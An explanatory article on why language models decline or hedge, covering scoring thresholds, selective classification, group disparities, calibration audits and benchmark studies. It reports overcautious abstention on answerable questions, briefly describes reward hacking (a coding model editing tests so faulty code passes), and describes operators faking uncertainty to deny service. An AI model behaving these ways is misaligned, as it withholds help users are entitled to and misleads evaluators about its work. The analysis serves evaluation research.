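# When language models decline or hedge to avoid penalties, and how evaluators can tell

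## What declining and hedging mean, and when they raise a score

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, which are computer programs that learn from large amounts of text how to produce more of it. A chatbot usually answers questions, but it can also say that it does not know, refuse, qualify its reply until it commits to nothing, or list what various people think.

Declining or hedging is often the best reply available. Language models produce false statements that read as smoothly as true ones (researchers call them hallucinations), and a model that declines when it would probably be wrong does less damage than one that makes something up. But developers use scores to train models and choose between them, and under many scoring rules a noncommittal reply cannot lose points. So a model may decline because it is likely to be wrong, or because training has made declining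 the safe choice whether or not it could answer correctly. A single "I don't know" looks the same in both cases. To tell them apart, evaluators need many questions, some arithmetic, and usually a second round of testing in which the model has to answer.

### Four ways of not answering

*Abstention* means giving no answer to a question. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. The model gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. If it had replied "I don't know", it would have abstained. Choosing an option marked "Unknown" on a multiple-choice test is also abstention.

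*Refusal* means declining because the request seems harmful or forbidden. A model that declines to explain how to make a nerve agent at home is refusing, even if it could describe the chemistry accurately.

*Hedging* means answering with so many qualifications or alternatives that no claim in the reply can be marked wrong, as in "It may be in spring, though autumn is possible too, and records differ." Vagueness alone does not make an answer a hedge. Kalai and colleagues contrast two answers about a birthday, "September 30" and "Sometime in autumn". The second is more careful, but a grader could still mark it wrong if the birthday were in May.

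A *multi-perspective answer* sets out several views without judging between them. For example, a model asked whether the voting age should fall to 16 might give the supporters' case and the opponents' case, then stop.

Researchers define abstention differently. Wen, Yao and colleagues, in *Know Your Limits*, a survey of the research, treat it as a spectrum that covers nearly all of these behaviors. They list five kinds of expression: the model says it cannot help, disputes the question, gives several perspectives without a preference, answers cautiously with a disclaimer, or offers nothing concrete for lack of knowledge. This broad definition suits a survey but works less well for diagnosis, because a model that is wary of chemistry questions would appear ignorant of chemistry. A narrower definition is more useful here. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) therefore scores only "epistemic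 abstention", where the model recognizes a gap in its own ability, and leaves out refusals that carry out a safety policy. Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, make the same distinction and also exclude questions that nobody could answer, so that every question in their tests has a checkable answer.

### When declining pays

Suppose a test gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for declining and minus L for an error, where L is zero or more. Let p be the chance that the model's best answer to a particular question is right. If the model answers, it expects to score

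p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−L) = p(1 + L) − L.

Declining scores 0 for certain. Answering is better exactly when p(1 + L) − L is above zero, which means when

p > L / (1 + L).

The right-hand side is the correctness threshold, t. With no penalty (L = 0), the threshold is 0, so any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than declining. The threshold rises to 0.5 when L = 1, 0.75 when L = 3, and 0.9 when L = 9. Some school examinations have long used such penalties. On a five-option question, a quarter-point penalty gives t = 0.2, the success rate of a blind guess.

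A tester can create the same incentives without negative marks. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, show that penalizing errors by L is strategically equivalent to giving t for an abstention, 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an error. Subtracting t from each score and dividing by 1 − t gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −t/(1 − t), which is −L, for an error. They prefer rewarding abstentions because it is easier to understand. For example, if declining earns 75% credit, guessing is the better choice when the answer is more than 75% likely to be right.

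The underlying rule is much older than language models. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) described the optimum rule for a pattern-recognition system that may reject a case instead of classifying it. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025) states the rule with a penalty of 1 for an error, 0 for a correct answer, and a fixed c for a rejection. The system should answer when its chance of error, 1 − p, is below c. Setting c to 1/(1 + L) gives the threshold above.

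The probability p depends on both the model and the question, so the questions that should go unanswered differ from model to model, and a stronger model should decline fewer. The threshold depends on the stakes, which the model may not know. Kalai and colleagues point out that an invented acronym does less harm than an invented capacity limit for an elevator. To address this, they propose stating the scoring rule in the question itself, which they call an open rubric.

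*Calibrated abstention* is declining exactly the questions on which p falls below t. *Penalty-driven abstention* also lowers the expected penalty, but it does not track p on each question, and whether it raises the score depends on how good the model is overall. The average score per question is the share answered × ((1 + L) × accuracy − L), where accuracy is measured on answered questions only. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) gives a simpler form for the version with a reward, in which the advantage over declining every question is the share answered × (accuracy − t). A model whose accuracy on the questions it answers is below t would therefore do better to decline them all. The score from declining every question is called the always-abstain baseline, and a heavy penalty makes it hard to beat.

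How a hedge scores depends on the grader. A strict grader marks a reply with no definite claim as "not attempted", so it scores 0 like any other abstention. A lenient grader gives credit if the right answer appears anywhere among the alternatives. A model with a 40% chance of being right with its first candidate and a 30% chance with its second can then name both and earn the point 70% of the time, which beats both committing to one answer and declining. Moon used a second language model to sort replies into correct, wrong and abstained, and notes that an abstention in such data is the grader's judgement of what a reply contains, which can differ from what the model states.

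The same arithmetic applies to refusals and multi-perspective answers, but what counts as an error changes. If human raters punish a harmful reply more than they reward a helpful one, refusing raises the expected score whenever harm seems likely enough. If raters disagree about politics and dislike hearing the other side's view, a neutral list of views raises it too. But a contested question may have no agreed correct answer, in which case evaluators can't compare the model's choices with its chance of being right.

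### Coverage, accuracy and the order of a model's answers

Researchers had been building systems that can decline to answer for decades when El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) gave the general theory, under the name selective classification, in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*. A selective classifier has one part that assigns a label to each case and another that decides whether to give that label as an answer. *Coverage* is the share of cases the system answers. *Risk* is the average loss on those cases, so when every error counts as 1, it is the error rate among answers given. *Selective accuracy* is 1 minus that error rate.

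Neither coverage nor risk means much alone. El-Yaniv and Wiener note that a system can reach zero risk by rejecting every input, and they study the trade-off between the two, which a *risk-coverage curve* shows. An evaluator draws the curve by sorting the model's answers from most to least confident, then lowering the confidence threshold step by step and recording the error rate among the answers that meet it. At full coverage, this is the model's ordinary error rate. If more confident answers are more often correct, the error rate falls as the threshold rises and coverage shrinks. If confidence is unrelated to correctness, the curve is flat apart from chance variation, and declining more questions reduces the number of answers without making them more accurate.

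A model's overall accuracy determines its best possible accuracy-coverage curve. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, describe an ideal system that accepts all of its correct answers before any wrong one. If it would get 58 of 100 questions right when answering everything, it makes no errors up to 58% coverage, and beyond that point its accuracy is 58 divided by the number answered. This standard is hard to meet because the system would have to foresee every error, including those caused by ambiguous questions or wrong answer keys.

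Getting close to the ideal depends on *ranking*, which is whether the model is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. People often confuse ranking with *calibration*, which is whether the model's confidence matches how often it is right. A model is perfectly calibrated if exactly 70% of the answers it holds with 70% confidence are right, and likewise at every other confidence level.

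Confidence scores can be perfectly calibrated but useless for ranking answers, or the reverse, as two hypothetical models show. The first attaches 80% to every answer and gets 80% of them right. It is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't indicate which fifth of its answers are wrong. The second attaches 99% to each right answer and 97% to each wrong one. It ranks its answers perfectly but is badly overconfident, and with a threshold of 0.75 it answers everything. Rescaling its 97% scores to 5% and leaving its 99% scores unchanged would make it decline exactly the questions it would have got wrong. Rescaling can't help the first model because all its answers have the same score.

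Rabanser and Papernot prove that changing the confidence values without changing their order leaves the same answers accepted at any given coverage, so selective accuracy at that coverage does not change. They also tested this on CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 100 categories. Dividing the network's raw scores by a constant, a common correction that can reorder answers slightly, improved calibration but barely changed the distance from the ideal curve. Averaging five separately trained networks, which does reorder answers, reduced that distance more than any other method they tried.

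A model needs both ranking and calibration to follow the threshold rule. Ranking determines which curve the model is on, and calibration determines whether a threshold of t puts it at the right point on that curve.

### Two models with identical figures

Suppose two models, A and B, each take a 100-question test with L = 1. Each declines 40 questions and answers 60, getting 48 right and 12 wrong, for a score of 48 − 12 = 36. Both have 60% coverage and 80% selective accuracy, so a published table would show no difference between them.

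Now the tester makes each model answer the 40 questions it declined. Model A gets 10 right and 30 wrong, which lowers its total by 20 points to 16. Model B gets 32 right and 8 wrong, which raises its total by 24 points to 60. Model A was right to decline, on the whole. By declining, Model B lost 24 points and withheld 32 correct answers from the user.

Zong and colleagues include this second round in their method. They ask for a best guess after each abstention and treat the decision to decline as a prediction that the guess will be wrong. Model A declined 30 of the 42 questions it would have got wrong (71%) and answered 48 of the 58 it would have got right (83%). Adding the two shares and subtracting 1 gives their measure of abstention quality, about 0.54 for model A. Model B declined 8 of the 20 questions it would have got wrong (40%) and answered 48 of the 80 it would have got right (60%),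 so its measure is 0, the score expected from declining questions at random.

The size of the penalty changes the scores and leaves these shares alone:

| Penalty L | Threshold t | A or B, declining 40 | A, answering all | B, answering all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 48 | 58 | 80 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 36 | 16 | 60 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 12 | −68 | 20 |
| 9 | 0.9 | −60 | −320 | −100 |

In the last row, model B gains 40 points by declining, although its choice of which questions to decline is as uninformative as before. Declining in any way helps a model whose accuracy is below the threshold, and both models in that row would have scored higher, at 0, by declining everything. So a rise in the score after a model starts to decline is weak evidence that it can tell which questions it would get wrong.

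The same problem occurs with real models. Zong and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-5 mini on PopQA, a set of factual questions that leans towards obscure subjects. When they told the model to say "I don't know" if uncertain, it answered 29% of the questions, and 22% of those answers were wrong. When they instead had it state a confidence for each answer and kept only the most confident ones, they kept answers to 56% of the questions, and 32% of those were wrong. The instruction produced a lower error rate, but under it the model gave fewer than half of the correct answers it had available, and its abstention quality was 0.35, compared with 0.48 for the cut-off on stated confidence.

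Forced answers are limited evidence of what a model knows. On four-option questions, blind guessing would get about 10 of 40 right, so model A's 10 might reflect no knowledge. On questions that call for a name or a date, 10 right answers would mean that it knew something. A model may also answer differently when the prompt changes, so the forced answer may not be the one it held back. A poor forced answer shows only that the model did not produce the right one under that prompt, so the model may be capable of more than its forced answers show.

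Totals also don't show how a model's chance of being right varied between questions. Model A's 10 right answers out of 40 would fit a 25% chance on every declined question, in which case it should have declined all of them. They would fit equally well with 10 questions it was sure to get right and 30 it had no chance of getting right, in which case it should have answered the 10 and scored 46. Asking each question several times, or comparing each decision with a separate measure of confidence, can help separate these cases. Model B's total is more informative. If its chance had been below one half on every declined question, the expected number of right answers would have been below 20, but it gave 32.

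### Reporting, selection and intent

Suspicion about a model that declines a lot usually mixes up three questions, and each needs its own evidence.

People who publish a model's accuracy can hide errors by leaving out its coverage, the share of questions it answered. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* gives the example of two models with an accuracy of 0.85, one that abstains on 5% of questions and one that abstains on 40%. If accuracy here means accuracy on answered questions, the first gives about 81 correct answers per hundred questions and the second 51. Publishing the abstention rate next to the accuracy, as the paper recommends, would reveal this difference without any new experiment.

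Even full and honest reporting of coverage, accuracy and score does not show whether a model declines the questions it is more likely to get wrong. Models A and B could still look alike on all three measures. To find out, evaluators need to force answers or estimate in some other way what the model would have got right.

Model B's figures cannot show whether the model intended to conceal anything. A habit of declining whenever a question mentions a date, for example, could produce the same figures without any intent to hide. Evidence of intent would have to be of another kind, such as reasoning in which the model works out the answer and then decides to withhold it for some purpose. Deliberate deception may also come from a system's operator rather than the model. Rabanser shows that an operator can make a system report false uncertainty for chosen inputs or groups of users, and so deny them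 service, while its overall performance stays high. One defence is to audit calibration, because faked doubt shows up as low confidence on cases that the system gets right, though such an audit does not reveal who intended the mismatch.

Calibrated abstention avoids penalties more effectively than uncalibrated abstention, so avoiding a penalty does not show that a model is abstaining for the wrong reason. A model that declines a question because it has a 0.3 chance of being right and errors lose a point is responding correctly to the scoring rule. Evaluators can distinguish the two kinds of abstention by checking what the decision to decline depends on across many questions. If it depends on the chance of being right, the model answers the questions on which it is reliable, and the ones it drops as the penalty rises are those it was least likely to get right. If it depends on something else,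 such as the topic, the phrasing or the mere presence of an "Unknown" option, the model will decline many questions that it could have answered. As Moon says, a high abstention rate is not evidence that a model is following a threshold.

### How training can produce the habit

Language models learn most such habits after their first round of training on text, when developers adjust them to behave as assistants. The simplest method is to show the model examples of good replies, including some that say "I don't know". Wen and colleagues cite two studies in which even this method made models more conservative and led them to decline too many questions.

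In *reinforcement learning*, the model, called the policy, produces outputs, a scoring procedure gives each one a number called the reward, and training makes highly rewarded kinds of output more likely. The reward doesn't include the reasons for the score, so if declining has scored better than answering on average, training can make the model decline more often in general, including on questions it would have got right.

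In *preference training*, people compare replies to the same prompt and choose the one they like better. Developers often train a second model to predict these choices and use its predictions as the reward for reinforcement learning. Other methods train the model directly on the comparisons. Either way, the model learns to give replies that raters approve of, and raters may approve of a modest or balanced reply without checking whether a better answer was available.

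*Reward hacking* is getting a high reward without doing the task the reward was supposed to measure. A coding model does this if it edits the tests so that its faulty program passes. The model doesn't have to plan this, since training strengthens whatever behavior scores well. When L is large, reinforcement learning can collapse into a state where the model declines every question. This is a borderline case of reward hacking, because the developer wanted answers, but if the model's accuracy is below t on every question, the 0 it gets for declining is the best score available.

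## Classifiers that may decline: whose errors disappear from the figures

The simplest system that can decline is a classifier, a program that assigns each case one label from a fixed list, such as "will repay" or "will default". It declines when its confidence falls below a threshold its operator sets. Evaluators don't need a second round of testing to get a forced answer, because the classifier has already computed a label for every case it declines. They can therefore see exactly whom abstention harms, and researchers have found that the harm can be very uneven.

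### Average accuracy rises while some groups lose

*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) used five datasets in which earlier work had found classifiers relying on misleading shortcuts. In one, classifiers detect fluid around the lung from a chest X-ray. Doctors often treat this condition with a chest tube, so a classifier can learn to look for the tube. It then does badly on patients who have the fluid but no tube, whom doctors may not have diagnosed yet. The other tasks, with their shortcuts in parentheses, were judging hair color in celebrity photographs (gender), telling waterbirds from landbirds (the background), spotting toxic comments (mentions of Christianity) and deciding how two sentences relate logically (negation words).

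The researchers split each dataset into groups by true label and shortcut. In the celebrity photographs, for example, one group was blond men, who made up 1,387 of the 162,770 training images. The researchers trained ordinary classifiers without using the group labels, then tracked each group separately as they raised the confidence threshold.

Average accuracy rose on all five datasets as the classifiers declined more cases. The group with the lowest accuracy before any cases were declined did much less well. Its accuracy fell on the celebrity photographs, and on the birds, X-rays and comments it sometimes rose a little and sometimes fell. On the sentence pairs, it rose from 65% to 75% when the classifier declined half of all cases, while the next-worst group rose from 77% to 95%.

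Jones and colleagues explain these results with the *margin*, which is the classifier's confidence when its prediction is right and the negative of that confidence when it is wrong. Confident correct predictions have large positive margins, confident errors have large negative ones, and unsure predictions lie near zero. Raising the threshold removes predictions from a wider strip around zero. The accuracy of the remaining predictions depends on how many lie on each side of the strip.

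Suppose a classifier handles 1,000 people in two groups:

| Group | Confident, right | Confident, wrong | Unsure, right | Unsure, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger (900) | 700 | 20 | 130 | 50 |
| Smaller (100) | 20 | 30 | 25 | 25 |

If the operator withholds the unsure predictions, overall accuracy rises from 87.5% to 93.5%. Accuracy rises from 92% to 97% for the larger group but falls from 45% to 40% for the smaller one. Half of the smaller group get no prediction, compared with a fifth of the larger group. Abstention removes 50 of the larger group's 70 errors from the figures, but only 25 of the smaller group's 55.

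An evaluator who forced the system to answer every case would not see this without looking at each group separately. The measure of abstention quality used by Zong and colleagues, which is 0 for declining at random, is 0.42 for all 1,000 people. For the 100 people in the smaller group it is −0.10, slightly worse than random.

Jones and colleagues also compared each classifier with an even-handed reference, which makes the same numbers of right and wrong predictions but spreads them over the groups at random. In the example, this reference would give the smaller group an accuracy of about 63%. The real classifiers were substantially less accurate than their references on the worst group.

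Their main theorem covers symmetric margin distributions, such as the bell curve, that are *left-log-concave*, meaning that the logarithm of the cumulative distribution is concave below the mean. For these distributions, a group's accuracy rises steadily with the threshold if it is at least 50% without abstention, and falls steadily if it is below 50%. The celebrity photographs fit this pattern, with the worst group's accuracy starting below 50% and falling. But real distributions are often lopsided. On the birds and X-rays, the worst group's accuracy started above 50%, rose and then fell, which the theorem does not explain.

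If low starting accuracy is the cause, raising it should help. Jones and colleagues trained new classifiers to minimize the error of whichever group was doing worst, instead of the average error. Abstention then improved accuracy for the worst groups too, at nearly the rate of the even-handed reference. But this training needs group labels, which developers often don't have.

Shah, Bu and colleagues (2021), in *Selective Regression Under Fairness Criteria*, showed that the same problem affects models that predict a number instead of a label. They proposed that every subgroup's performance should improve as coverage (the share of cases answered) falls. *The Margin Knows the Background* (2026) examines uneven abstention in models that process both images and text, and reports how many cases in each group get an answer as well as how many answers are wrong.

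Both figures matter, because a developer can fix one by making the other worse. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) describes a method that keeps every group's error rate under a fixed limit. Its ethics statement acknowledges that a group with a structurally high error rate will then always get fewer answers. Checking only a few broad groups may also miss the problem, because abstention based on confidence affects small subgroups more, according to *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026).

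Abstention rates can also be similar across groups. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) tested models that predict whether students will answer questions correctly, with a threshold that made them decline about 20% of cases. The rate was 19–22% for female students, male students and those of unspecified gender. It was higher for older students, at 22–29% in school years 9 to 11 compared with 15–18% in years 5 to 8, probably because older students get harder questions. An uneven rate can therefore reflect real differences in difficulty, so evaluators need to check accuracy before treating it as a fault.

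### An audit for false uncertainty

These disparities can arise without bad intent, but an operator can also deliberately make a classifier decline to decide chosen people's cases, which Rabanser and Papernot call "strategic abstention". *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a lender that wants to turn away certain applicants. Rejecting them outright might attract a regulator's attention, so the lender labels them "uncertain" and sends them into a long review that many will abandon.

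An institution can fake this uncertainty while leaving the predicted labels almost unchanged, so an auditor who checks only accuracy finds nothing wrong. The proposed audit therefore checks calibration, which is how closely stated confidence matches accuracy.

The auditor first needs reference data, a set of cases with known correct labels that includes enough people from the affected group. Preferably the auditor collects cases that the institution has not seen, because the institution could choose easy ones if it supplied the test data itself. The auditor does not have to guess which group is affected, because the method sorts cases by the model's confidence rather than by personal characteristics.

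The model then predicts a label for every reference case, including those it would normally decline. The auditor divides the confidence scale into equal bins and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct predictions. The model passes if the gap in every bin stays below a publicly stated tolerance.

Suppose a model is genuinely uncertain about 40 of the 1,000 cases in the reference data. It assigns them 60% confidence and gets 24 right, so its confidence on these cases is perfectly calibrated. Tampering then moves another 60 cases into the same confidence bin, although the model gets 56 of them right. The model is now right on 80 of the 100 cases in the bin, 20 percentage points above its stated confidence. Genuine uncertainty would not produce this gap, because a well-calibrated model is wrong about 40% of the time when its confidence is 60%.

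An institution could close the gap between confidence and accuracy by letting both fall, but an ordinary accuracy check would then expose it. When Rabanser and colleagues lowered confidence without protecting the correct labels, accuracy for the targeted borrowers in a loan dataset dropped from 94% to 51%.

The audit would be easy to cheat if the institution could report false confidence scores, and few companies would hand over their model to prevent this. A *zero-knowledge proof* solves both problems. It is a cryptographic procedure that lets one party prove a statement about hidden information without revealing anything else. The institution commits to a model, so it cannot swap in another during the audit. It then proves that this model produced the predictions on the reference data and that the calculation for each bin is correct. The auditor learns only whether the model passed.

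Rabanser and colleagues tested the approach on five datasets, with these results (gaps are in percentage points):

| Data | Group made "uncertain" | Accuracy, before and after | Average gap, before and after | Gap in targeted bin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated points | One rectangular area | 97.6%, 97.6% | 3.3, 9.1 | 37 |
| Object photographs | Willow trees | 84.0%, 83.9% | 6.6, 18.2 | 58 |
| Faces, by age | White men | 56.9%, 57.0% | 6.7, 17.3 | 33 |
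| Loans | Under-35s with low credit scores seeking home improvement loans | 91.7%, 91.8% | 0.9, 2.9 | 11 |
| Incomes | Married people in professional specialty jobs | 85.0%, 84.9% | 1.1, 2.3 | 9 |

Accuracy barely moved, but calibration got worse every time. The average calibration gap weights each bin by its number of cases, so it is a weak test when the targeted group is small. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an auditor might tolerate an average gap of 1 to 3 points, since no real model is perfectly calibrated. At a 3-point limit, the tampered loan and income models would both pass, while the object and face models would fail even before tampering. Checking each bin works much better, but the auditor still has to know how large a gap to expect from an honest model of the same kind, which the researchers recommend measuring first.

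Milder tampering is harder to detect but less useful to the institution. In the mildest version tested on the loan data, the gap in the targeted bin shrank from 11 points to 4, but the confidence scores of targeted and other borrowers overlapped far more. A threshold would therefore no longer separate the two groups cleanly.

The audit's main weakness is its dependence on the reference data. As the researchers removed more of the targeted group from these data, detection became less reliable on every dataset. When they removed the whole group, only slight underconfidence remained, probably because the tampering had also affected similar cases. The loan data contained 9,000 reference cases, about 194 of them from the targeted group. A sample of 500 with the same proportions would contain about 11, too few for a dependable estimate. Gaps can also cancel out if the model is overconfident about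 other people in the same bin, because their errors offset the targeted group's suspiciously good results.

Computing time is a further limit for large models. The proof took 0.42 seconds per case for the loan model on a laptop, or about an hour for the full reference set. For the face model, it would take an estimated 333 seconds per case, or 18 days in total.

Models can also become miscalibrated by accident, so Rabanser and colleagues treat a failed audit as a reason to investigate. Passing does not prove that the system treats people equally. If a classifier is less reliable for one group and its confidence reflects this, it can pass and still decline to decide far more often for that group.

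### Hiding an uncertain prediction or showing it with a warning

*Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) examines whether such a system would be lawful in the United Kingdom when a person makes the final decision. It compares two designs. With *selective abstention*, the system hides an uncertain prediction and the person decides unaided. With *selective friction*, the person sees the prediction with a yellow flag warning that the model is unsure.

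They think neither design is likely to count as direct discrimination, because a model's uncertainty depends on many things besides group membership. The greater risk is indirect discrimination. Under the Equality Act 2010, a neutral rule is unlawful if it puts people with a protected characteristic, such as race or sex, at a particular disadvantage and is not a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim.

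Hiding predictions can create such a disadvantage. Applicants from groups with sparse credit records would go to manual review more often, wait longer and depend more on an individual loan officer's judgement. The lender could reply that avoiding mistakes is a legitimate aim, but it would also have to show that hiding predictions is reasonably necessary when less discriminatory options exist, such as recalibrating the model, setting thresholds by group or using a flag. A flag keeps everyone in the same process and preserves whatever information the prediction contains. Sargeant and colleagues therefore consider friction legally preferable.

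Whether the flag leads to fairer decisions depends on how people react to it. Sargeant and colleagues worry most about cases where the model leans towards granting a loan, the flag appears, and the officer refuses. They cite evidence that most human overrides are either no better than random or favor people who already have an advantage. This weakens the case for flags, but also the case for abstention, which leaves the same officer to decide with less information.

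The best argument for withholding is that people follow bad predictions even when they know the model is unsure. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, asked 198 people whether wildlife photographs contained an animal, using only photographs on which the model had deferred to humans. Participants were right 58.4% of the time with no message and 61.9% when told only that the model had deferred. The published averages imply about 59% when they also saw the model's prediction, a condition close to selective friction. But the experimenters had chosen the photographs so that the model was right on exactly half, which meant its predictions carried no useful information overall. Predictions that are right 70% of the time might still be worth showing.

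Withholding predictions also changes how people decide. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025), 259 clinicians chose treatments for hospital patients who were short of breath. On conditions where the model tended to be wrong, clinicians made the right choice 62% of the time without AI, 50% when they saw its predictions, and 55% when the system withheld them and indicated that it was deferring. But they failed to give a needed treatment in 42% of cases when predictions were withheld, compared with 31% without AI. Some may have taken a withheld prediction to mean that the patient did not have the condition, although they had been told otherwise.

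To get these results, the experimenters used the known diagnoses to hide every wrong prediction, along with a few correct ones. A real system has to rely on its own confidence, so it would still show some confident errors. The clinicians who saw wrong predictions got no warning, so the study supports hiding errors over showing them without warning, but does not compare hiding with flagging. Withholding is easiest to defend when the hidden predictions are close to worthless and reviewers would otherwise follow them. Even then, the operator should check whether reviewers mistake an abstention for a "no".

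## Short factual questions: how the scoring rule makes guessing or silence pay

A classifier's operator sets its threshold directly, whereas a chatbot learns when to answer and when to decline during training. Developers judge the results of that training largely by test scores. If a test's scoring rule rewards silence or guessing, the top-scoring model may simply be the one whose tendency to guess or decline suits the rule. Questions with one short, checkable answer show this most clearly.

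The truthfulness score in *TruthfulQA*, an early benchmark (a standard test for comparing models), favored silence. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote its 817 questions to catch models repeating popular misconceptions, such as the belief that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. They counted an answer as truthful if it asserted nothing false, so a model could get a perfect truthfulness score by replying "I have no comment" every time. They therefore added a separate score for informativeness, or whether an answer gives relevant information. The larger models they tested were generally less truthful than the smaller ones but more informative, so part of the smaller models' lead in truthfulness may have come from answers that said very little.

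### When errors cost nothing

Most popular benchmarks instead encourage guessing. They give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, which puts the correctness threshold at zero. Kalai and colleagues prove that declining is then never the best response, however unsure the model is. Their proof assumes a finite list of possible answers, at least one of which the grader will accept, so some answer always has a chance of being right.

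Kalai and colleagues looked at ten influential evaluations from four leaderboards in mid-2025, including GPQA (graduate-level science questions), SWE-bench (repairs to real software) and Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions from dozens of fields). Nine gave essentially no credit for "I don't know". On SWE-bench, for example, a model that admits it can't find the fault scores the same as one that submits a broken repair. The exception was WildBench, where a language model rates replies to real users' messages on a ten-point scale. Even there, the researchers think an "I don't know" might get 3 or 4 for being unhelpful, while a fair reply with some factual errors would get 5 or 6.

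They argue that developers choose data, designs and training methods by these scores, and so end up selecting for models that guess. The survey shows that the incentive exists, but not how strongly developers responded to it. At least one OpenAI model declined more often and lost some accuracy as a result.

That model is gpt-5-thinking-mini, a small version of GPT-5. Kalai and colleagues compared it with an older model, o4-mini, when they presented their work on OpenAI's website in 2025. The comparison used SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The first three rows below give their figures per hundred questions, and the last three give the scores when each error loses L points.

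| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini | Declining everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declined | 52 | 1 | 100 |
| Right | 22 | 24 | 0 |
| Wrong | 26 | 75 | 0 |
| Score at L = 0 | 22 | 24 | 0 |
| Score at L = 1 | −4 | −51 | 0 |
| Score at L = 3 | −56 | −201 | 0 |

On accuracy alone, o4-mini beats gpt-5-thinking-mini by two percentage points, but it gives 49 more wrong answers per 100 questions. A penalty of about 0.04 points per wrong answer is enough to reverse their order. If each wrong answer loses a full point, both models score below one that never answers, because fewer than half of their answers were right (46% for gpt-5-thinking-mini and 24% for o4-mini).

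The table doesn't show whether gpt-5-thinking-mini declined the right questions. A rerun by Kalai and colleagues gives some evidence. They asked the questions once as written and once with a note saying that only correct answers earn credit, so the model should guess if unsure. Without the note, GPT-5 mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong and declined the rest. With the note, it answered almost everything and got 21.8% right, overtaking o4-mini, which stayed at about 20%.

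This works as a forced-answer test. GPT-5 mini answered about 62 more questions per hundred and got about 6 more right. If its other answers stayed much the same, it was right on roughly one in ten of the questions it had declined, compared with 43% of those it had chosen to answer. It would score about 0.46 on Zong and colleagues' measure of abstention quality, where declining at random scores 0. So it mostly abstained when it was really uncertain, and a plain accuracy score penalized it for doing so. It still answered too often for a test with L = 1, where being right 43% of the time loses points.

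### Putting the penalty in the question

Graders have usually penalized errors without telling the model beforehand, so the model can't know whether a wrong answer will lose it no points or nine. Kalai and colleagues propose solving this with open rubrics, which state the scoring rule in each question. When there is no penalty, the question includes an instruction to make a best guess. The same model can then guess in one test and hold back in another, and evaluators can check whether its behavior changes with the penalty.

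They concede that hidden rules are closer to ordinary use, since people rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a question. A hidden rule with penalties suited to each question could also test whether a model can estimate how much harm an error would do without being told, which open rubrics don't test.

Their main experiment tested a narrower claim, that stating the rule would reward developers for adopting a method that reduces false answers. They used all the SimpleQA questions and four models: Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5, xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The method was a consistency check in which a model answered each question twice, independently, and then judged whether its answers agreed. If they did, the first answer stood; otherwise the reply became "I don't know".

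The researchers ran the models with and without this check, first on the plain questions and then with the rule stated, at thresholds of 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 (L = 0, 1, 3 and 9). The table shows scores per hundred questions for the two lower penalties. The score to the right of each arrow is the one with the check.

| Model | Rule unstated, L = 0 | Rule unstated, L = 1 | Rule stated, L = 0 | Rule stated, L = 1 |
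|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 → 61 | 43 → 52 | 71 → 73 | 46 → 55 |
| GPT-5 | 49 → 42 | 5 → 28 | 50 → 51 | 18 → 30 |
| Grok 4 | 49 → 36 | 2 → 21 | 49 → 51 | 22 → 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 → 34 | 7 → 14 | 46 → 47 | 14 → 17 |

The check lowers every model's accuracy, as the first column shows, so a developer might leave it out. But it also reduces wrong answers. Subtracting the second column from the first gives the number of wrong answers, which fell from 44 to 14 per hundred for GPT-5 and from 30 to 20 for Claude Opus 4.5. For GPT-5, the check withheld about 7 right answers and 30 wrong ones, so about a fifth of the withheld answers were right. This share was highest for Gemini 3 Pro, at about a third. Withholding such answers loses points at L = 0 and gains points at L = 1, as the threshold rule predicts.

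With the rule stated, the check helped in every column, including the one with no penalty (L = 0). That last result is less impressive because the researchers changed the method there. Since declining is pointless without a penalty, they had the model pick the better of its two answers instead of comparing them and possibly declining. A developer who knew that a benchmark counted only accuracy could do the same without any rule in the question. Stating the rule lets one system choose between the two methods.

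When the models were told to guess, Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy changed the most, rising from 37% to 46%. The results without a stated scoring rule imply that it had declined about a third of the questions, while the other three models had answered at least 90%. Someone looking only at accuracy would have mistaken some of Claude's caution for ignorance.

At the two higher penalties, all four models scored below zero without the check, so each would have scored higher by declining every question. Most declined more often as the threshold rose, but they still answered many questions on which they were less reliable than the stated rule required. Telling a model the threshold evidently doesn't ensure that the model follows it. The researchers used default settings and did not equalize costs, so these results are a poor basis for ranking the models.

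### A scoreboard that subtracts errors

Some scoreboards already penalize errors. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes one run by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and compares AI models. It originally had 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics, from law to software engineering. The instructions tell the model that it should answer only if it is confident and that declining is better than giving a wrong answer, but they don't give a number for how much better.

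A second language model sorts the replies into correct (c), partially correct (p), incorrect (i) and not attempted (a). The main score, the Omniscience Index, is

100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a).

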